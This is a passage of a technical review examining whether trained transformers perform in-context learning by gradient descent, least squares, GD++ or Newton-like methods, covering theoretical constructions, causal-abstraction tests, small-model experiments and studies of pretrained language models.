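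The two methods also nearly agree on inputs that are less specially chosen. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the prompt is long, their sample covariance is close to the identity, and one gradient step with a learning rate near 1 almost reaches the least-squares solution. With five-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels, the best single step leaves 23% of the squared error for 20 examples but only 0.6% for 1,000.

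Many gradient steps are even harder to distinguish from least squares. The best prompts for distinguishing them have inputs that vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.01 and the learning rate is 1. Each step then removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second direction, so about 60% of the initial error in that direction is left after 50 steps, whereas least squares removes all of it.

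Akyürek and colleagues compared algorithms on prompts with fewer examples than input dimensions, where many weight vectors fit perfectly and different methods can choose different ones. Such prompts distinguish least squares from methods like averaging the labels of the nearest examples, but not from gradient descent that starts at zero and runs to convergence. Suppose the only example has input (1, 1) and label 2. Least squares gives the shortest weight vector that fits, which is (1, 1), although (2, 0) and (0, 2) also fit. Gradient descent from zero moves only along the direction of the input, so it also ends at (1, 1).

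The gradient-based methods in the comparison were a single step on all the examples and a single pass through them one at a time. The deeper transformers matched least squares much more closely than they matched either of these methods. This rules out one step but leaves open whether the networks reach the least-squares answer through many steps or through a closed formula.

### Competing constructions for one task

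Constructions exist for both of those possibilities, so they don't help to choose between them. Akyürek and colleagues build gradient descent and closed-form ridge regression from the same four operations, each of which a single transformer layer can perform: moving numbers between tokens, multiplying matrices, dividing by a number, and applying a fixed linear map.

The closed-form version needs the inverse of XᵀX + λI, where the rows of X are the inputs and λ sets the strength of regularization. Akyürek and colleagues avoid a full matrix inversion by starting from the inverse of λI and correcting it for one example at a time, using the Sherman–Morrison formula:

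(M + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − (M⁻¹xxᵀM⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀM⁻¹x)

With one-dimensional inputs and λ = 0.1, the inverse starts at 10. On the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), it becomes 10 − 100/11 ≈ 0.909 after the first input and about 0.099 after the second. Multiplying this last value by the sum of xy, which is 20, gives a weight of 1.98. A smaller λ would bring the weight closer to 2.

Both theorems are about the same type of network, and both hold regardless of what a particular trained network does. Each shows only that the architecture can run a given algorithm, so together they give no reason to think a trained network runs one algorithm rather than the other.

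The size of a network's vectors doesn't show which of the two algorithms it runs. The ridge construction uses vectors whose size grows as d², while the gradient construction's grow only as d, but these sizes are only sufficient, and a cleverer construction might need less. Akyürek and colleagues found that trained networks came close to ridge regression with vectors of size 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones, well below the 64 and 256 that d² would suggest.

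Hagiwara gives a much smaller closed-form construction for fitting a line with an intercept. The least-squares slope is the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara's network has two layers of linear attention and tokens with only four entries. The first layer subtracts the averages, the second computes the covariance and the variance, and LayerNorm does the division. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, which is proportional to the variance of the inputs because the construction makes the entries that don't hold the variance very small.

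Hagiwara trained this architecture ten times, with new data and new starting weights each time. The training target was the least-squares prediction, a more direct signal than the correct label. To see whether a trained network divides the way the construction does, Hagiwara computed the inverse of the input variance and the factor by which the second LayerNorm scales the query token for each of 1,000 new prompts. In the construction, these are proportional.

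The correlation between them ranged from −0.005 to 0.93 across the ten runs and exceeded 0.9 in only two. Accuracy was a poor predictor of the correlation. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51, and two runs with almost the same test error (0.00072 and 0.00074) had correlations of 0.91 and 0.10.

The networks with low correlations must adjust for the variance in some other way, perhaps partly in the first layer. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs per prompt, a predictor that replaced the variance with a constant would have a squared error of about 0.04, while the worst of the ten runs had an error of 0.0027. So networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task to similar accuracy, ended up with different internal computations, and a construction described only some of them well.

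### When two descriptions count as one algorithm

Gradient descent and closed-form regression give different predictions on some prompts. However, one gradient step from zero is the same arithmetic as a kernel-weighted sum of labels, so no experiment on a one-layer network could provide evidence for one description over the other.

Von Oswald and colleagues consider the kernel description limited because it comes from looking at a single layer. Two gradient steps show why. The prediction is still a weighted sum of labels, but the weight on yᵢ is now

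(η/N) xᵢᵀ (2I − (η/N) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ) x_query

In the original worked example, η/N is 0.05, so the bracket equals 2 − 0.05·5 = 1.75 and the two-step weight is 1.75 · 0.5 = 0.875, as before. In ordinary kernel smoothing, an example's weight depends only on its similarity to the query, apart from a common normalization. In several dimensions, the bracket is a matrix built from every input in the prompt, and it changes the similarities. We can still call the result a weighted sum, but "repeat the same step" is now the shorter description.

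A network could also compute this formula directly, by adding up the xₖxₖᵀ and then applying the bracket. Its predictions would match those of two gradient steps on every prompt, but its intermediate values would differ. In the gradient descent construction, the first layer changes the labels from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, while the direct calculation never produces these numbers. Identifying the algorithm would therefore require more than its outputs, such as these intermediate values.

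Deciding which intermediate values count as the same is difficult. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses two small circuits that receive two pairs of symbols and check whether the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The first circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The second checks only the first pair on its own, computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and passes that answer on. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but one can infer this from the two values it does store, the first pair's result and the final answer. The states of the two circuits therefore correspond one-to-one.

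The two circuits respond differently to interventions. In the first, overwriting the result for the first pair changes the final answer accordingly. Getting the same effect in the second requires replacing the rule that produces the final answer. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, but they doubt that this would explain much about how the second circuit works.

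A workable standard for transformers counts two descriptions as the same algorithm if a simple recoding turns the intermediate values of one into those of the other, and overwriting a value in one corresponds to overwriting a value in the other. By this standard, one gradient step from zero is the same algorithm as the kernel sum, but two gradient steps are a different algorithm from the direct formula. These classifications depend heavily on which recodings count as simple.

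### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit.

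They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. To test an assignment of variables to neurons, they overwrote a variable in both the network and the algorithm with the value it would have on another input, then checked that the two still gave the same output. With just two candidate algorithms, 159 different assignments passed perfectly, and none used more neuron values than it needed to pass.

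As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still didn't single out one explanation.

XOR makes this problem look worse than it would be for regression. It has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The intermediate values of gradient descent are real numbers that vary from prompt to prompt, so a set of neurons is much less likely to match them by accident. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in unimportant connections. The number of explanations fell with more tasks, which suggests that richer behaviour reduces the ambiguity but doesn't necessarily remove it.

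### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so looking for particular neurons that hold it is often too narrow a search. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They look for the algorithm's variables among the resulting numbers, overwrite them, and convert the numbers back into activations. The more complicated they allow the map to be, the more algorithms will appear to fit.

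Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Their theorem needs a few further assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are with text or floating-point numbers.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from some activations in each layer.
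- The algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers.

If a layer's activations determine the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from them any value that the algorithm would have at that point. When someone overwrites this value, the map can convert the result into activations that produce the right output. A deep transformer with exact least-squares predictions would therefore align perfectly with the closed-form algorithm, and also with any iterative algorithm that reaches the same answer and fits into its layers.

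They then tested how easily one can learn such maps. In one task, a language model reads about two people, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm aligned almost perfectly even with language models whose weights were still random. Those models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation.

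Like the transformer constructions, this theorem is an existence proof, and it doesn't show that training will find the maps it proves exist. For one algorithm in another task, the learned maps stayed at about 50% accuracy, although a perfect map should exist. The alignment also largely failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

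### Narrowing the choice

One reply is to restrict the alignment map, usually to linear functions. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier work in which rotating a layer's activations was enough to find the two-pair circuit in a trained network. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only with the fully trained language model, and alignment improved roughly as the model's ability to do the task improved.

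The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive here but cannot give a formal reason for it, and a network might well store a variable nonlinearly. Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary models to read the least-squares weight vector from their transformers' activations, and a nonlinear model did better than a linear one. A search limited to linear maps could therefore miss an algorithm that a regression network runs.

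Constructions are useful here even if they aren't evidence about training, because they specify where each quantity should be before anyone looks. In the network of Proposition 1, the label entry of each token holds the remaining error after each layer, and it can be read without a fitted map. If a trained network has these values in these places, the match is much stronger evidence than one that depends on a flexible map. A mismatch is weaker evidence, since the network may store the same values in another form.

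Another reply is to require interventions. Suppose a two-layer network takes two gradient steps on the original worked example with learning rate 0.1. Between the layers, a researcher raises the first label from 1.5 to 2.5. The second gradient step then adds an extra 0.05 · 1 · 3 = 0.15, so the prediction should rise from 2.625 to 2.775. If the second layer didn't use the remaining errors, a change of exactly this size would be a coincidence. But interventions are not enough by themselves, because the 159 assignments found by Méloux and colleagues all passed such tests, and so did the maps for random language models. Passing is good evidence only if the researcher fixes the mapping in advance or keeps it simple.

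Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should, above all, predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. They accept that an unrestricted map can show implementation in a minimal sense, since it lets people control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. Their emphasis on new inputs fits the learned maps' failure on new names. It also fits the regression example, where (1, 2) and (3, 6) distinguish two algorithms that no choice of labels could distinguish on inputs 1 and 2.

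Free parameters weaken this test too. On any single prompt where the average of xy isn't zero, some learning rate makes one gradient step agree with least squares, so distinguishing the two takes at least two prompts. The same problem affects GD++, which also has fitted parameters. If the comparison algorithm is first fitted to the network, the problem extends to attack-transfer tests, which check whether inputs designed to mislead one model also mislead another.

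Results outside the training distribution are also easier to interpret when the network and the algorithm agree. If they disagree, the network may be running a different algorithm, or it may be running the proposed one with arithmetic that is accurate only within a certain range, such as the GeLU approximation of multiplication.

The architecture determines how many alternatives the tests have to rule out. For a single linear layer trained on the Gaussian regression data of Mahankali and colleagues, a low enough loss points to one particular gradient step. With more layers and LayerNorm, a network can also divide, so closed-form regression becomes a plausible alternative and a low loss no longer favours gradient descent. Language models are much closer to these deeper networks than to the single linear layer.

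## Experiments that compare small trained transformers with the constructions

Since 2022, researchers have used small transformers to test whether training produces networks like the constructions. The match is closest for a single layer of linear self-attention and gets weaker as the networks become more like ordinary transformers.

### One linear layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear self-attention on noiseless regression problems. Each prompt had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, and a new Gaussian weight vector generated the labels. Training started from small random weights and used 2,048 new problems at every step. They also took the constructed layer of Proposition 1, with a starting weight of 0, and searched for the learning rate with the lowest loss on 10,000 problems. They then compared the two layers on 10,000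 validation problems.

These prompts separate the candidate algorithms well. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the best single gradient step leaves about half of the squared error, while least squares leaves none. The researchers ran five tests:

- **Prediction distance.** They measured how far apart the two layers' predictions were. A small distance rules out algorithms that give different answers on ordinary prompts, but not ones that differ only on unusual prompts.
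- **Sensitivity.** They compared the derivatives of the two predictions with respect to the query input. In a linear layer, this derivative is the weight vector that the layer has implicitly fitted to the examples. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way. It cannot detect a wrong learning rate, which changes only the length, so they also measured the distance between the vectors.
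- **Weight interpolation.** They corrected the weights for scale, averaged them with the constructed weights and measured the loss. Two networks can make identical predictions and still fail this test. If a prediction depends on a product ab, the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give 1, but their midpoint gives about 1.56.
- **Shifted inputs.** They changed the size of the inputs and labels, and drew inputs from other distributions. If the inputs are twice as large, the learning rate is far too high, and the gradient step has about five times the squared error of always predicting 0. Least squares would still be exact. A trained layer that fails in the same way as the gradient step is therefore unlikely to be running a more robust method.
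- **Repetition.** They applied the same layer up to 50 times, although training had used it only once. This also tests weights that had no effect on the training loss, such as those that change the inputs.

The trained layer agreed closely with the gradient step on all five. Both diverged when repeated at full strength, but improved steadily, with the same loss, when each update was multiplied by 0.75. After the correction for scale, the match was also visible in the weight matrices.

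The theorem by Mahankali and colleagues, published the following year, explains much of this. Their symmetry argument also works for uniform inputs, because flipping or swapping the axes leaves the distribution unchanged. Any layer of this kind that reaches the lowest loss must therefore take the gradient step. The experiment adds evidence that training reaches that loss from ordinary random weights, which the convergence proofs do not cover. In some runs, the loss barely fell for a long time and then dropped suddenly, and adding a second attention head removed these delays.

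### Several layers and GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues next trained two layers with shared weights. The network did better than two steps of plain gradient descent, and its similarity to them declined during training. A modified algorithm, which they named GD++, fitted much better. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer of GD++ replaces every input x with

x − γXXᵀx

where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is an adjustable number. This acts as a preconditioner that depends on the prompt, unlike the fixed matrix in preconditioned gradient descent.

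The change helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ measure this variation, and GD++ changes an eigenvalue λ to λ(1 − γλ)². For prompts with 25 examples, the researchers found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 problems, and trained networks had a γ of about 0.099. With this γ, GD++ compresses the range to 0.095–1.5, which reduces the ratio of largest to smallest from about 80 to about 16.

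To match networks with five separate layers, GD++ needed a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. Its predictions and sensitivities then matched the networks' almost perfectly, and both had a loss close to 0. Weight interpolation had worked for the two shared layers, but with five separate layers it generally raised the loss, possibly because deeper networks have more equivalent weight settings. Agreement also weakened on inputs far from those in training. The evidence for five layers is therefore mostly about behaviour and doesn't extend to the weights as it does for one layer.

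The evidence suggests that GD++ is more than a new name for whatever the trained network does, even though it was formulated after plain gradient descent failed and has adjustable parameters. The researchers trained those parameters on the regression problems, as they did the transformers, rather than fitting them to the network's outputs. With ten parameters tuned for accuracy, GD++ reproduced the predictions of a network with about 2,400 weights, though many of those weights are redundant. The values of γ were also close to those that best even out the eigenvalues. GD++ does not appear in one-layer networks because the altered inputs affect only the layers that follow.

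A second criticism is that linearity makes agreement easy. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that every layer of every linear transformer maintains a linear model of the data, whatever its weights. A match between two linear models is less surprising than a match between two arbitrary functions, but the fitted weight vector must also change correctly from prompt to prompt. Unrelated directions in ten dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, so linearity alone does not explain values near 1 over thousands of prompts. The criticism is stronger against extending the result to ordinary transformers, which can compute many things that linear ones cannot.

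### Softmax, feed-forward networks and classification

Even with two heads, a softmax attention layer matched the sensitivities of the gradient step less precisely than a linear layer did. Networks with LayerNorm had a higher loss than gradient descent on ordinary prompts but a lower loss when the inputs were much larger than in training. This lower loss counts against the hypothesis that they run gradient descent.

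Von Oswald and colleagues also tested Proposition 2, in which a feed-forward network first transforms the tokens. Each prompt contained ten points from a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. They compared a trained transformer with a feed-forward network whose output layer takes one explicit gradient step. The two models produced similar curves both before and after the step. The researchers gave both models the same random starting weights in the parts they share, so the similarity after the step comes partly from the similar features both models work on.

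In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) applied the same alignment tests to classification, with five classes and 100 examples in five dimensions. Their trained linear layer matched the ordinary gradient step of their construction, and their softmax layer usually matched the kernel step. They chose the kernel step's two free parameters to achieve low loss, not to match the trained layer.

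Most of the softmax layers attended to the examples nearest the query and copied their labels, as the construction does, but some attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The construction therefore describes the more common of two solutions that the same training setup can produce.

### Newton-like methods

In late 2023, the main alternative to the gradient descent hypothesis was Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax and a causal mask. The prompts had up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output map on that layer's activations. They then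 looked for how many steps of a known algorithm gave predictions closest to each layer's.

The version of Newton's method they used starts with a rough guess M at the inverse of S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and improves it by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

The estimated weight is M times the sum of the products of each input and its label. In the worked example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and the sum of products is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the next values of M are 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.1992, so the weight goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.875 and about 1.992. The relative error starts at 1/2 and each step squares it, giving 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 reduces the error by only a quarter each step.

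Each transformer layer between the third and the ninth made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers matched hundreds of steps. The researchers also trained on inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on such data, but the transformer did as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on ordinary data. A fixed preconditioner in the weights could not explain this, because the researchers chose new directions for each prompt.

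Fu and colleagues also wrote down weights with which a transformer runs Newton's method, using one layer per iteration plus eight more. Running 21 iterations this way would take 29 layers, but their trained network had only 12, so it cannot have been running their construction layer by layer, even though its predictions fitted the algorithm. They do not claim that it was, and because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed a similar relationship to the layers, they conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

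This finding at first seemed to contradict the work on GD++. A few months later, Vladymyrov and colleagues largely removed the conflict by proving that GD++ is itself a second-order method. It converges at the same rate as Newton's method: the number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and with log log(1/ε) for an accuracy of ε.

The speed comes from the shape of the formula λ(1 − γλ)², which is flat at its peak, where λ = 1/(3γ), so eigenvalues near the peak become almost equal. If they start within 10% of this point, they end up within 0.8% of each other. A second layer with a suitable γ reduces the spread to about a thousandth of a percent. Once all the eigenvalues are equal, a single gradient step with the right learning rate reaches the least-squares solution.

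Fu and colleagues cite this theorem as support for their own claim. The theorem shows that fast convergence is not enough to distinguish GD++ from Newton's method. It does not show that the GPT-2-style network runs GD++, because the two groups studied different architectures. Liu and colleagues later found that trained transformers stop gaining accuracy with depth and generalize poorly to larger solutions, so either account can hold only approximately and within a limited range.

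### Noise that varies between prompts

GD++ describes linear transformers trained on problems with a constant noise level. Vladymyrov and colleagues gave each prompt its own noise level, with 20 examples and ten-dimensional inputs, so a good predictor has to estimate the noise. When the inputs vary about equally in all directions, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution by roughly n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 5.

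Networks restricted to GD++ performed about as well as ridge regression that used one noise estimate for all prompts. Less restricted linear transformers did much better. With five or more layers, they matched or beat ridge regression that used a carefully tuned noise estimate for each prompt.

Vladymyrov and colleagues traced the improvement to two operations that GD++ lacks. One shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on their sum of squares, which increases with noise. The other mixes the labels into the inputs, which mainly makes later gradient steps smaller on noisy prompts. Two extra numbers per layer are enough for both operations. The resulting updates also include a momentum-like term that carries part of one step into the next.

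The optimizer that training finds therefore depends on the task, even in a purely linear network. It can also depend on the parameterization. When training used only two noise levels, networks with full weight matrices had lower error at those levels than networks with diagonal matrices, but higher error at noise levels not used in training.

### Models trained to predict sequences

In the experiments so far, researchers trained networks directly to solve regression or classification problems from examples. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) moved closer to language modelling by training networks to predict the next element of a sequence. Most of the sequences came from linear systems in which a hidden matrix turns each element into the next.

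A single linear layer again matched one gradient step almost exactly when its input tokens already combined neighbouring elements. To get this fit, the researchers also had to learn the step's initial weight matrix.

Six-layer linear networks were harder to explain. The researchers found a formula with only 16 parameters for each attention head, which has 3,200 weights, that reproduced the trained network almost perfectly and passed the interpolation test. However, they found the formula "difficult to interpret" as an optimizer and could not connect it exactly to their multi-layer construction. They then used probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes for the next element and for preconditioned inputs both became more accurate in deeper layers. This fits their hypothesis, but a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses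 it.

They also tested ordinary softmax transformers by replacing one attention layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. When the sequence elements had enough dimensions, the loss barely changed unless they replaced the first layer. That layer copies the preceding element into each token, which requires sharply focused attention. On this kind of data, linear attention approximates most of a trained softmax network reasonably well.

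One test looked for a characteristic mistake. After training on sequences, the transformers received ordinary regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The copying layer pairs every token with its neighbour, so it correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but also treats x₂ as a label for y₁. Least squares applied to the same pairs gave an error curve similar to the transformers'. In both cases, the error rose slightly over the first few examples before it fell. Many algorithms can predict accurately, but far fewer would make this particular mistake, so the test is more informative than another comparison of low losses.

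### How many tasks the network has seen

A construction for regression works for any weight vector and stores no particular tasks. A trained network might instead memorize its training tasks and use the prompt only to identify the current one. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports both behaviors in the same kind of transformer, depending on how many different regression tasks its training data included. The total number of training sequences stayed the same.

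With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of the best possible Bayesian estimator for those tasks. This estimator averages the weight vectors from training, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt, so it works well on the training tasks but fails on new ones. With more than about 2,900 tasks, the transformer could solve new tasks, and its learning curves resembled those for an unlimited supply of tasks. The Bayesian estimator would still have had a lower loss on the training tasks, so the network generalized because it did not fully optimize its training objective.

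Von Oswald and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained their single linear layer repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. With very few problems, such as 128, the layer did not align with gradient descent, while with more than 2,048 the alignment was almost perfect. The models in the two experiments are too different for the similar thresholds to mean much, but both experiments show that a construction that describes a network well when it is trained on many tasks can describe the same architecture poorly when it is trained on few.

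The amount of computation during training also affects what a transformer learns. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that has to output the weight vector of a regression problem after several passes through the same network. Using more passes in training moved the solution towards a gradient descent solver that works on any dataset. Performance on unfamiliar data improved even when the training loss was already zero, so the difference could not have been detected from the training loss alone.

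Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the effect of task diversity at the level of circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states. Depending on K and on the length of training, the networks used one of four strategies:

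- predicting from how often each state had appeared in the prompt
- predicting from how often each state had followed the current one
- using the overall frequencies to identify a memorized chain, then applying its probabilities
- identifying a memorized chain in the same way from pairs of neighbouring states

All networks began by using the overall frequencies. When K was small, they then memorized the chains, and when K was large, they abruptly switched to counting pairs. When K was intermediate, they first counted pairs, which works on new chains, but lost this ability as they memorized the chains with further training. A description of such a network may therefore be correct at one point in training and wrong later.

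Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The networks that counted pairs used an induction head, a known two-layer circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. In the networks that memorized from pairs, the first attention layer fetched the preceding state, and the second pooled information about pairs across the whole prompt into a summary of the chain. The network then used this summary to retrieve the right probabilities.

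The induction head illustrates the identifiability problem. If each state is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, least-squares regression of the next state on the current one gives exactly the frequencies that the induction head computes. Someone who saw only the outputs could mistake the network for a least-squares optimizer, but the traced circuit gets the same answer by matching and averaging, without the successive corrections of gradient descent.

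### Inputs designed to mislead

If two models run the same algorithm, an input built to mislead one should mislead the other in the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) used this idea to compare trained transformers with standard algorithms. The inputs had 20 dimensions, and each prompt had 40 examples. An attacker could alter one or more of the examples to force a chosen prediction for the query.

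The worked example shows why such attacks can distinguish algorithms. One gradient step with learning rate 0.1 predicts 1.5 for the query 3. To force a prediction of 10, an attacker can change the second label from 4 to about 32.3, since 0.05 · (2·1·3 + 32.3·2·3) ≈ 10. Least squares predicts 40 on the altered prompt. The attack disrupts both methods, but only the gradient step produces the target prediction. Distance from the target is therefore a more specific measure of similarity than loss of accuracy.

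Anwar and colleagues proved that changing a single example can force the one-layer linear transformer analysed by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett to make any prediction. Attacks calculated from their formula also worked almost perfectly on linear layers trained in the usual way, which further supports the one-layer result. On GPT-2-style transformers of several depths, the same attacks made the predictions less accurate but did not produce the intended prediction, so these transformers do not take one gradient step.

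Least squares, which earlier work had proposed as the algorithm of deeper transformers, did not fit well either. Under attacks built against least squares, only some of the transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares. Attacks built against the transformers caused much larger disagreements, so the transformers seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks. With both kinds of attack, the disagreement grew as the attack's target moved further from the correct answer.

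An attacker who changed only labels generally had to change several of them to force a chosen prediction from an eight-layer GPT-2-style model. This is hard to reconcile with least squares, Newton's method, GD++ or gradient descent from zero. Their predictions are all linear in the labels, so a large enough change to almost any one label would produce any desired output. Either the trained model departs from all of these algorithms when a label is extreme, or the search for attacks missed some. Such a departure would not be surprising, since softmax and LayerNorm limit how much one token can contribute.

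Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks designed for one transformer worked on others that differed only in the random seed used for training. They altered the inputs of three examples in each prompt and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers and progressively worse between larger ones, even though the models were similarly accurate on ordinary prompts. They suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds. If so, a correct account of one trained network might not apply to another that differs only in its seed.

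They acknowledge that the test is not mechanistic and does not show whether two models run different algorithms or the same algorithm with different parameters. Small numerical errors could produce the same pattern, because an attacker looks for the inputs on which a model's approximation is worst, and these may differ between seeds even if the method does not. The comparison also covered only a single gradient step and exact least squares. A few layers of GD++ or a fixed number of Newton iterations can fall well short of least squares on a prompt with unusually large inputs, so poor transfer from least squares does not rule out these methods as approximate descriptions.

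## Evidence from pretrained language models

In the regression experiments, each prompt had its own weight vector, so the examples were the only source of information about the answer. Few-shot prompts for language models often also require information the model learned from its training text. In the prompt "Japan: yen. Mexico: peso. India:", the two examples only indicate that the task is to name a currency, which isn't enough to work out the answer, "rupee".

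A few-shot prompt may mainly identify a task the model already knows. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from classification and multiple-choice tasks, where random labels in the prompt often reduce accuracy only modestly. Random labels would ruin a regression prompt, because the prediction after a gradient step from zero is a weighted sum of the labels.

An internal optimizer could still be adjusting a few numbers that set how much weight each known task gets. It would need little information from the labels if the inputs and the format already indicated the right task. But that learner would differ from the linear model in Proposition 1, which learns everything from the examples. Anyone who claims that language models learn by gradient descent therefore has to specify which inner model the forward pass updates.

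### Attention rewritten as a weight update

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) treat the language model itself as the inner model and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on examples of one task.

Their argument starts with a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training example adds the product of an error signal eᵢ and an input xᵢ to the weights. For a new input q, the layer's output is

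(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢᵀ) q = W₀ q + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · q)

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the errors as values and the old inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues then apply the same step in reverse. They remove the softmax from an attention layer and split its sum over tokens into a part for the question and a part for the examples:

W_question q + Σᵢ (V xᵢ)(K xᵢ)ᵀ q = (W_question + ΔW) q

Here V and K are the value and key matrices, the sum runs over the tokens of the examples, and W_question collects the terms from the question's own tokens. Dai and colleagues call the vectors V xᵢ "meta-gradients" and treat ΔW as a weight update that the examples produce.

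The algebra is correct, but it relies only on splitting a sum in two. Like Ren and Liu's equivalence for softmax attention, it holds for any weights, including random ones, so it provides no evidence about how a particular GPT model learns. It also holds for any text, including text without solved examples.

The rewriting also does not require an error signal. In Proposition 1, the value matrix computes the starting model's error on each example, but in the rewriting V xᵢ can be any linear function of the token. The original worked example has examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3. If the value matrix returns each token's input instead of its label, the layer adds 0.05 · (1·1 + 2·2) · 3 = 0.75. Under the rewriting, this counts as an update of ΔW = 0.25, even though changing the labels would not affect it.

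### Comparisons with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also tested their hypothesis on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text classification datasets. To make fine-tuning resemble in-context learning, they used the same examples (at most 32) in the same order, trained on each one once, and changed only the key and value matrices.

The table shows the smaller model's accuracy in percent. The last row covers only the questions the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning, and gives the percentage of these that in-context learning also got right.

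| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | AGNews | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.5 | 39.3 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.9 | 39.5 | 73.0 | 77.8 | 65.3 | 55.4 |
| In-context learning | 92.7 | 45.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 57.1 |
| Shared corrections | 91.8 | 66.7 | 97.1 | 87.2 | 83.1 | 87.5 |

Dai and colleagues take the high figures in the last row as a sign that the two procedures behave alike. However, some overlap is inevitable when in-context learning is so accurate. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the model got 29.5% of the questions wrong without examples and 7.3% with them, so in-context learning must have corrected at least three quarters of the original mistakes. Any method that corrects this many will probably share most of fine-tuning's corrections. The last row also leaves out the corrections that only in-context learning made. There must have been many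 on SST2, where in-context learning raised accuracy by 22 points and fine-tuning by only 3.

They also compared how the two procedures changed the attention layers' outputs. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, versus about 0 for random changes.

As further support, they added a term to attention by analogy with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. Average accuracy on six few-shot tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the added term is a decaying average of the value vectors, which gives recent tokens more influence. Giving recent tokens more influence could help a language model whether or not its attention layers perform optimization.

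### The 2023 re-examination

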